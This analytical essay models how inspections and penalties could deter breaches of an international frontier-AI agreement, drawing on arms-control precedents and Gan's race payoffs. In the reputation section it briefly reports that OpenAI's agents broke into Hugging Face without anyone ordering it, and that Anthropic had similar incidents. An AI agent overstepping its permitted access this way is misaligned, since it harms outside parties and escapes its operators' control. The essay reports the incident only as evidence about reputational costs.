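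Some evidence suggests that competitors discount danger when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that risked a loss. Their choices varied with their position in the race, not with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Unsafe players endangered only themselves, however. A government might be more careful with a risk to its whole population, or less careful with one that it shares with everybody else.

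The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a less artificial example. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test, which the United States carried out anyway. So when a government believes that a rival is close behind, its G may fall by less than the table suggests.

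### Infinite values

The second premise, that no finite penalty outweighs the advantage, is true by definition if the advantage is infinitely valuable, but the theory behind the model does not allow infinite values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will act as if maximising the average of some numerical payoff. One of these conditions, continuity, requires that if somebody prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they find exactly as good as B.

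An infinite gain violates the continuity axiom. If A is infinitely good, any gamble between A and C is better than a certain B, however small the chance of A and however bad C is, provided C is not infinitely bad. A government with such preferences would start a covert project with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, even if it were 99.9 per cent sure that inspectors would catch it. It would have the same reason to start a war that slightly raised its chance of the gain. If it also thought extinction infinitely bad, the expected payoff of a project that could lead to either the gain or extinction would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

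Payoffs that are finite but have no upper limit cause a milder problem. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The average prize is infinite even though every possible prize is finite. Some versions of expected-utility theory rule this out by requiring payoffs to have an upper bound. A gamble with only a few outcomes, like the choice in an inspection game, avoids the problem as long as each payoff is finite.

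Governments do not treat powerful weapons as infinitely valuable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. It dismantled them all in 1990 and 1991. Argentina and Brazil had much of the technical capability to build such weapons but chose not to. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s. However, none of these countries could have dominated the world with its weapons, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a government would give up for an advantage it thought decisive. South Africa's case also shows that detection can fail, since the country refused international inspection of its reactors and foreign governments did not realise how far its programme had got.

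Even a finite gain G can be too large for visits to deter covert development. In the running example, visits cannot deter if G is more than four times L. This threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, and the two may be connected. If one country's victory would give it power over all the others, those others have a strong motive to make L very large. An agreement can also reward compliance, for example by sharing the benefits of safe AI. If the gain is 24, a reward worth 2 that goes only to parties that comply lowers the required visit rate from 1 to about 0.92.

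### When nobody knows the gain

Visits would not deter a party whose gain from a violation was unlimited. If the gain is unknown, the effect of visits is uncertain. Suppose the inspector knows only that the gain, G, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. At a visit rate p, with L = 6 and d = 0.8, a party expects to lose by violating if its gain is below 6 × 0.8p / (1 − 0.8p).

| Visit rate | Highest gain deterred | Share of parties deterred |
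|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 24 | 60% |

Raising the visit rate from 0.75 to 1 deters three times as many additional violators as raising it from 0.5 to 0.75. Under these assumptions, infrequent visits leave the inspector's side much worse off. Suppose, as before, that it loses 12 from a missed violation, 2 from a caught one and 1 from a visit. Its average loss per site and month is then 7.7 at a visit rate of 0.5, 5.4 at 0.75 and 2.6 at 1. If d also rose to 0.87, monthly visits would deter almost everyone.

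With other beliefs about G, the same extra visits may deter no additional parties. If half of all parties would gain 3 from a violation and the other half 100, a visit rate just above 0.42 deters everyone in the first group, but no rate deters anyone in the second. An inspector who used the average gain of 51.5 would conclude that visits were pointless, although they could deter half the parties. Calculating the share deterred across the whole range of possible gains is better than starting from a single best guess.

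The percentages are the chances of deterring a single power, but an agreement between two powers has to deter both. If the two gains were independent, monthly visits would deter both powers 36% of the time, and a visit rate of 0.75 would do so about 5% of the time. The true chances are probably higher, because both gains depend on the same facts about what AI can do, so if one power has little to gain, the other probably does not have much to gain either.

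Modellers have no good way to estimate the missing value, and Gan assumes one. Even in the container model, where the stakes are at least partly financial, estimates of the cost of acquiring and smuggling a bomb range from $2 million to $5 billion.

### Why past behaviour does not reveal the gain

A party's choice to comply reveals very little about G, even though economists often infer what people value from what they choose. A party that complies at a visit rate of 0.5 shows that its gain is below 4, if it believes the announced rate, detection probability and penalty. The gain could be 3.9 or zero, so the inspector still does not know whether the party would comply at 0.4. A party that violates at the same rate of 0.5 shows only that it believed its gain was above 4.

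The inspector also cannot always tell whether a party has violated, since an undetected violation looks the same as compliance. If G is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, 90 per cent of parties violate at a visit rate of 0.5. After a month without a finding, the inspector's estimate of the chance that a given party is violating falls only to about 84 per cent. It keeps falling with each further month without a finding, but more slowly if the same concealment defeats every visit.

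Long records are also less informative for AI because the gain from a covert training run can change over time. A country that had no use for such a run in 2024 might gain a great deal from one in 2028, when the same chips would produce a more capable system. No agreement on frontier AI has existed long enough to leave a long record anyway. Asking the parties does not help much, because a government that wants fewer inspections has a reason to understate its gain, and one that wants concessions for signing has a reason to overstate it.

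The inspected party may not know its gain either. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound, which would have made a bomb practical, to 44 tons, which would have made it infeasible. A government planning a covert AI project today would have to guess how much computation the project needs, whether the resulting system would be controllable, and how far ahead of its rivals it would be.

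Whether inspections deter a party depends on the gain it expects, even if that expectation is badly wrong. Suppose that a successful project would be worth 200 and a failed one nothing. A government that gives the project a 10 per cent chance of success expects a gain of 20, and a visit rate of 0.96 deters it. A government that gives it a 15 per cent chance expects a gain of 30, and no visit rate is high enough to deter it. Advisers could easily disagree by that much. An optimistic adviser could therefore cause a violation that a better-informed government would not have attempted, and that violation could destroy the agreement even if the project never had a chance of success.

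### What races under uncertainty look like

Formal models of technology races examine how such guesses affect behaviour. They describe competition without an agreement, but they are relevant to the gain G because a party considering whether to break an agreement is deciding whether to start such a race in secret.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The winner's system either works or causes a disaster that affects both. The disaster is worth 0 to each state, a successful win is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system works is worth something in between, or 0 if the two are bitter enemies. A parameter called decisiveness measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and luck matters more when it is low.

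The model covers three cases, in which each state knows nobody's capability (not even its own), only its own, or both states'. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Knowing nobody's capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners would help it.

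Two states that learn each other's capability compete less if they are far apart, but may sacrifice nearly all safety to get ahead if they are close. The model's formula for the case where the slightest lead is decisive gives an example. Suppose losing does a state harm worth 0.9 of the prize, and capability is measured on a scale where giving up all safety is worth 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk, while one that is ahead by 0.45 accepts an even chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, open information about capability is more dangerous than secrecy when a lead is very decisive, and safer when it is less so.

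*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds that the lagging state's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are. When hostility is only moderate, or when the lagging state has little capability, that state holds off from using a risky technology for as long as it remains behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as finding that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when the rivals are moderately hostile but raises it when they are bitter enemies.

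Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the American reaction to Soviet boasts about long-range missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles in great numbers, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. This case and the others in the paper were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. But the episode shows that a government with a large intelligence service can misjudge its rival's progress and act on the mistake for years.

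Inspections of AI developers would affect these beliefs as well as the risk of getting caught. An inspector who examines training code and data learns roughly how capable a country's systems are. If the reports reach the other side and show a wide gap, a covert attempt to catch up will look less promising. If they show that the two countries are nearly level, and both think a small lead would be decisive, the expected gain from a secret effort to get ahead goes up, and so does how often inspectors must visit to deter it. An inspectorate can limit this danger by reporting only whether each party complied. But a government that knows nothing about its rival's progress may imagine the worst, as the US Air Force did.

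## Whether detected violations are punished

The calculations so far assume that a party always suffers the loss L once inspectors catch it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned this assumption as the first inspection games were appearing. In his 1960 RAND paper, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. In "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article quoted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001), he wrote that even excellent inspections will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

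One more parameter brings his question into the model. Let r be the probability that a finding leads to punishment, and suppose that a violator who escapes punishment keeps the gain. Violating then pays G − pdr(G + L) on average, and the deterrence threshold becomes

p = G / (dr(G + L)).

In the running example (G = 4, L = 6, d = 0.8), an r of 0.5 raises the necessary visit rate from 0.5 to 1, or a visit every month. If r is lower, no visit rate deters a violation. The largest gain at which monthly visits still deter a violation also falls, from 24 to 4. An inspectorate can ask for more visits or better instruments, but r depends on governments, boards and courts.

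A heavier penalty can make up for a low r. If L rises from 6 to 16 while r stays at 0.5, the threshold returns to 0.5. But governments may be less willing to impose the heavier penalty, and if r drops to 0.25 as a result, the threshold is 1 again. (This is separate from the penalty paradox, in which the inspector responds to a heavier penalty by visiting less.)

Iklé also distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If the injured state only restores the balance, L is zero and the threshold is 1 / (dr), which exceeds 1 unless detection and response are both certain. Iklé described the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that states must show in advance that they will go further, by spending more on defence and accepting the risks of a sharper arms race.

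### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon analyzed the country's nuclear waste and found a mismatch which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have explained the mismatch. On 1 April 1993, the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

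A UN document records that the Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The board suspended non-medical technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency. That October the United States agreed to arrange for new power reactors in return for a freeze on the existing programme. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had been instrumental in bringing North Korea to this point.

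The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The board again referred the case to the Security Council, which expressed "concern" in April. The Council imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea reported a nuclear test and more than 13 years after the board's first finding.

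The inspectors found the plutonium discrepancy within months, and the main failure in the years that followed was not acting on it. They later missed the enrichment programme, at a time when North Korea allowed them only to monitor the freeze.

The sanctions have since had some effect. In March 2024, a UN panel that had reported on breaches since 2009 found that North Korea still depended on illicit imports for some of its missile materials. Later that month Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, which ended the panel but left the sanctions legally binding. Davenport (2024) explains in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that Russia was by then using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, although the sanctions forbid North Korea to export arms. Russia had once supported the sanctions, but CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the veto as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to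 undermine them.

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) says the agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) say the country wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can demand an end to the sanctions. If it succeeds, its violation will have helped to end the sanctions imposed as punishment.

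### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The threat led Syria to declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and give them up for destruction.

But Syria declared only 26 locations, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared sites.

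The OPCW had more success in identifying who was using the weapons. Its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to an American statement reprinted by HSToday, the Syrian government had carried out at least 50 chemical attacks since 2013.

The convention's members formally penalised Syria on 21 April 2021, voting 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) calls this largely symbolic. But The Trench, a disarmament blog, notes that it was the first time in the convention's 24 years that members had used its sanctions article. The rules do not allow expulsion, and Syria Direct, a news site, described further UN sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. They had vetoed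 such a resolution in February 2017.

Some governments punished Syria outside the convention. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017, and a year later the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. Each operation was a response to one chemical attack. There were at least 50 attacks, so r, the probability that a detected violation is punished, was at most 0.04 for military punishment. With an r that low, even certain detection deters only a government that would lose at least 24 times as much if punished as it would gain if unpunished.

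Syria began to comply fully only after insurgents overthrew President Bashar Assad in December 2024. The new government opened hidden sites to inspectors, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper, reported that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Roberts observed in 2001 that states rarely return to compliance without a change of regime.

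### Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. From July 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, largely in the open, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

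Inspectors easily detected these breaches. They knew less about several undeclared sites, where they had found traces of uranium that Iran never fully explained. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause of the 2015 nuclear arrangements to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. Sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing that vote but could not use its veto to block their return. The clause worked as its drafters intended, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

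The bombing also made inspection harder. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium Iran had declared at the bombed sites. An ninh Thủ đô, a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that he urged Iran to take step-by-step technical measures to let inspectors return. A military response can punish a violator and lower d at the same time.

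Iran has suffered heavy penalties, but they did not closely track its behaviour. If L is 6 and a party expects sanctions half the time even when it complies, it loses 3 on average by complying, so getting caught adds a loss of only 3. The deterrence threshold then rises from 0.5 to 4 / (0.8 × 7), or about 0.71. If the party is certain it will be sanctioned whatever it does, getting caught adds no loss.

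### Why governments hold back

Punishing a violation usually harms the punisher too, through lost trade, spending or a risk of war, and it comes too late to prevent that violation. Its main benefit is to discourage later violations, which helps every member of the agreement. Suppose one of ten members can impose sanctions that would lose it 3 units of value but bring every member, itself included, 1 unit. The ten together would gain 7 units, but the state imposing the sanctions would lose 2.

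Many members may also see little danger in the violation. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took limited interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to accept it and join the penalties. The United States made this easier by presenting weak evidence in earlier cases, such as when it claimed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons in South-East Asia and Afghanistan.

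Roberts still thought states were better prepared to punish violations in 2001 than in 1961. All five permanent members of the Security Council had joined the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the worst violators were isolated states rather than great powers, and the great powers broadly agreed that the treaties were useful. That consensus has since weakened. Russia protected Syria and now protects North Korea. Under an agreement on frontier AI, the suspected violator could itself hold a veto.

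These three records probably make r look lower than it is for most states. A government with a powerful protector has more reason to cheat, so such governments make up a large share of the known violators. States that would face a prompt and severe response are more likely to comply, and their compliance leaves no record of a penalty. The three records therefore show that r can be very low for some parties, but an inspectorate should not apply their average to every party.

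### Penalties between AI powers

Withholding advanced chips is one way to penalise a state that breaks an AI agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would monitor how each country regulates frontier AI. Only countries that met its standards could import state-of-the-art chips. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making these chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off a state's supply without the Security Council, which should make r higher than it was for Syria.

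Cutting off a violator's supply of chips could still do it little harm. A country that has already gathered the chips for a covert project can keep using them and loses only later supplies. A cut-off would also do little to the United States, where the leading chip designers are based. China already faces American export controls, and if these stay in place whatever it does, they do not deter it from breaking an agreement.

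Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States to deny China these chips unconditionally. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They cite the precedent of the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew that Germany was rearming in breach of it but lacked the political will to respond. The precedent supports their doubts about enforcement, but if chip sales are already permanently banned, the United States cannot threaten to stop them as a penalty for cheating. That threat might otherwise discourage cheating, so their policy would make the cheating they predict more likely. They would answer that slowing China down is worth more than any promise it might make.

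Dodge and Hochberg also give reasons to doubt that a cut-off would hold. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips whose destination they had allegedly misrepresented, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. (By the article's own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part that contains these examples.)

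Returning to the race is a simpler threat, and Gan works out when it is credible. It resembles what Iklé called restoring the balance, because the violator loses only what the agreement was worth to it. If the agreement was worth 2, the visit rate needed to deter a violation is 4 / (0.8 × 6), or about 0.83, even if the other side is certain to respond. If it was worth less than 1, no visit rate is enough. A violator whose secret work has given it a head start would lose even less. The threat is most effective against a government that fears the race itself.

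Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage rival AI projects, which would be a harsher deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage avoids some of the difficulties that protected Syria and North Korea, because the attacking state benefits directly from stopping its rival and does not need anybody's vote.

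Critics doubt that such a system would stay stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that it may arise by default, but argues that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. The precedents it cites are Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea's programme has continued to grow, so these examples are weak evidence of what the United States and China would dare to do to each other.

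*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race because deterrence slows both sides down. But it warns that covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects become better protected. The scheme would then depend on threats of missile attack, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by saying that they are describing a relationship that may soon exist anyway, not calling for attacks, and that careful management could prevent escalation. That is a fair defence of studying the scheme, but it does not make a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres more credible.

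Sabotage is also a modest penalty in the model, because it mainly takes away the gain. If a project cost 1 to build and sabotage destroys it, L is 1, and deterrence requires a visit every month even if sabotage always follows a finding. If the violator also loses an agreement worth 2 to it, L is 3 and the threshold falls to about 0.71. Open attacks could add much more to L, but with a lower r.

### Fines and licences for AI companies

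A government can punish a company within its borders without going to war or asking the Security Council. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 15 million euros if that turnover is below 500 million euros.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. The Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the fine is even smaller relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), and three per cent of that is $600 million. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). If that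 is right, OpenAI takes in $600 million in about three days.

A fine also leaves the company with its gain, unless the regulator takes that away by other means. Even if detection and punishment are certain, the fine can then deter only if it is larger than the gain. According to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026), OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a violation raised that value by 1 per cent, the owners would gain $14 billion, while the maximum fine on a turnover of $70 billion would be $2.1 billion.

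Most breaches of the Act would earn a company far less than the fine. A fine of hundreds of millions is probably enough to make filing a safety report on time worthwhile. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost a large provider much more than the fine.

Limited liability sets another ceiling on L. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a developer has assets of 6, raising the penalty from 6 to 100 changes nothing for its owners, although the harm from a dangerous system could far exceed those assets. The problem is worst for small or nearly insolvent developers, whose owners keep the gains from taking risks while others bear most of the losses. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to price the risk. A company worth over a trillion dollars could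 lose much more, but only if someone is willing to impose so large a penalty.

Withdrawing a licence to train frontier models would threaten a developer's main business. Under Belfield's proposals, governments could halt training runs that broke the rules and stop an uncooperative company from accumulating advanced chips. But customers, investors and the state itself may depend on the company by the time it breaks the rules, so the government has strong reasons to choose a lighter penalty.

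Governments have dropped investigations of major domestic companies under pressure. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office ended a corruption inquiry into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism. The United States continued its own investigation, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty there and paid $400 million. A foreign regulator may therefore act where the home government will not, though it usually has less power to stop the company's work.

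The American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reports, in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (September 2026), that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A competent auditor with full access could make d high, but the accord sets no legal penalty for violations the auditor finds. Any deterrence has to come from the reactions of customers, investors, staff and legislators.

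### Reputation and personal liability

Such reactions can begin as soon as a finding becomes public, whether or not a government acts. If publicity costs the violator R each time, the deterrence threshold becomes

p = G / (d(r(G + L) + R)).

When r is 0.5, a reputational loss (R) of 3 lowers the visit rate needed to deter violations from 1 to about 0.63. Even without formal punishment, monthly visits deter them if R is above 5.

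Volkswagen's experience shows how large these costs can be. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days, and the affair has cost it more than 30 billion euros in fines, compensation and repairs. But Volkswagen had cheated for years, presumably because its staff expected nobody to find out. Publicity also works best where inspectors can publish their findings, and many developers would resist this, citing commercial secrecy.

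It is less clear that AI companies would suffer as much. A few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, The Business Times put the company's annualised revenue above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). Axios's later figure is far higher, so the incident does not seem to have driven customers away. This is weak evidence about deliberate violations, since nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in and customers may have judged it an accident. Anthropic had similar incidents, which also left customers with fewer blameless suppliers to switch to.

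Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much to punish states caught violating an agreement, because "memory is so short". A government that wants foreign investment or further agreements has more reason to care about its reputation than North Korea does.

Personal liability can deter violations at a much lower r. The manager in the earlier example, who would receive a quarter of the gain and bear the whole loss, complied at any visit rate above 0.18. If only one finding in five leads to that loss, such as a ruined career or a prison sentence, a visit rate of about 0.89 still deters the manager, but no visit rate would deter the company. An American court sentenced one Volkswagen manager to seven years in prison.

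Legislators could make this easier to enforce by requiring a named executive to certify each report on training runs. American law has required this for company accounts since 2002, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report. A prosecutor would then need to prove that the executive knew the report was false, but not that the company intended to break an agreement on AI. Executives might avoid learning what their research teams are doing, so the law would also have to require them to ask.

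## How quickly a violation must be found and how much inspection will be accepted

Even a guaranteed penalty may be useless if inspectors find the violation after the violator has what it wanted. The simplest way to model this in an inspection game is to set a deadline for detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) uses such a deadline, called the critical time, which is the longest inspectors can take to detect an illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives. The inspector makes a fixed number of visits, and the inspected party violates at most once. If the next visit after a violation comes after the deadline, the violator keeps the whole gain, G, just as it would with no visit.

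Take two periods, each as long as the critical time, and one visit, which the inspector can make at the end of either. With the numbers of the running example (G = 4, L = 6, d = 0.8), the inspected party's average payoffs are:

| | Visit at the end of the first period | Visit at the end of the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Violation at the start of the first period | −4 | 4 (the visit is too late) |
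| Violation at the start of the second period | 4 (the visit is already over) | −4 |

An inspector who chooses between the two dates by tossing a coin brings the average payoff from either violation to zero, the same as complying. The deterrence threshold of 0.5 therefore still applies, but it is now the chance of a visit within each critical time. The monthly visit rates in earlier examples in effect assumed a deadline of one month. (An inspected party that sees the visit happen in the first period knows that the second is safe, which is Dresher's problem again. The 2001 article covers both cases.)

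A game with a deadline must include gains and losses, while a game about how soon inspectors find a violation can leave them out. Finding a violation one day after the deadline is worth no more than never finding it, so Avenhaus and Krieger have to assign payoffs from the start.

### Nuclear deadlines

Avenhaus and Krieger trace the idea of a critical time to the IAEA's conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The first two columns below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The last column shows how many visits a year would meet a threshold of 0.5 per deadline.

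| Starting material | Conversion time | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 18–26 |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds, or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 9–26 |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 2–6 |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 0.5–2 |

The estimates are cautious. They assume the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process on dummy parts and assembled everything in the bomb except the nuclear material. They also leave out the time to transport the material and put the weapon together.

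According to an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, although it can be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that nothing is undeclared. If detection takes as long as conversion, very little time is left to respond. The Washington Institute, a think tank, divides the time available in the case of Iran into detection time and action time, the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. It estimated that inspectors would need perhaps two weeks at worst to notice a violation that Iran did not try to hide, but that administrative delays and disputes could easily take several months. The American government wanted an agreement that would keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. If disputes took six months of that year, a little over five months would remain for action. With plutonium metal, detection, disputes and action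 would all have to fit into ten days.

### Deadlines for AI

A training run can be as fast as the quickest nuclear conversion. If 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, 1,600 of them could perform 10^24 in the same time, and 16,000 could do it in less than a day. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prohibits training above 10^24 operations. Frontier training uses far more computation and usually occupies thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would have longer to find it.

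These times also shrink as the supply of chips grows. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. At that rate, a computation that took a developer 12 months could take three months a year later. Nuclear deadlines can also shorten, because a state with a large enrichment plant needs less time than one with a few centrifuges. However, inspectors can usually watch a large plant being built.

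The deadline for finding a violation is less clear for AI, because a finished training run may give a country no decisive advantage until it improves the model further or puts it to use. Gan's November 2026 article describes an illustrative path from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because better models speed up the research.

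The 18-month figure is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Published forecasts for the same stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The IAEA is far less uncertain about plutonium.

### Plan A

Gan wants to test Plan A, an agreement that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's authors think people can delay superintelligence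 but not prevent it.

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Their analysis, he reports, puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy requires. Gan does not model that change, only whether two governments that had reached such an agreement would have reason to keep it.

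### Gan's four payoffs

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with the paused leader, because about 81 per cent of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. This catch-up time is the response window, during which the leader can still restart and keep its lead.

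Each government can pause or advance. Gan supposes that survival is worth 1 to a country and full control over the future another 4, and that each country gets half the control if both pause or both advance. In a catastrophe, both countries lose all of this value. The probability of catastrophe is 0.1 if both pause, 0.2 if only one advances and 0.4 if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

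| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With an agreement, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower accepts, both pay for it. Each then decides in secret whether to advance. If one advances and inspectors expose this within the response window, the other chooses whether to restart or keep waiting.

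### When the threat to restart is credible

Gan solves the game backwards, starting with the country that has just learned of the violation. It restarts, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. Restarting wins back half the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but the country spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.2 because the race increases the risk to its survival. If full control were worth less than about 2.7 instead of 4, restarting would not be worthwhile and the threat to do so would not be credible.

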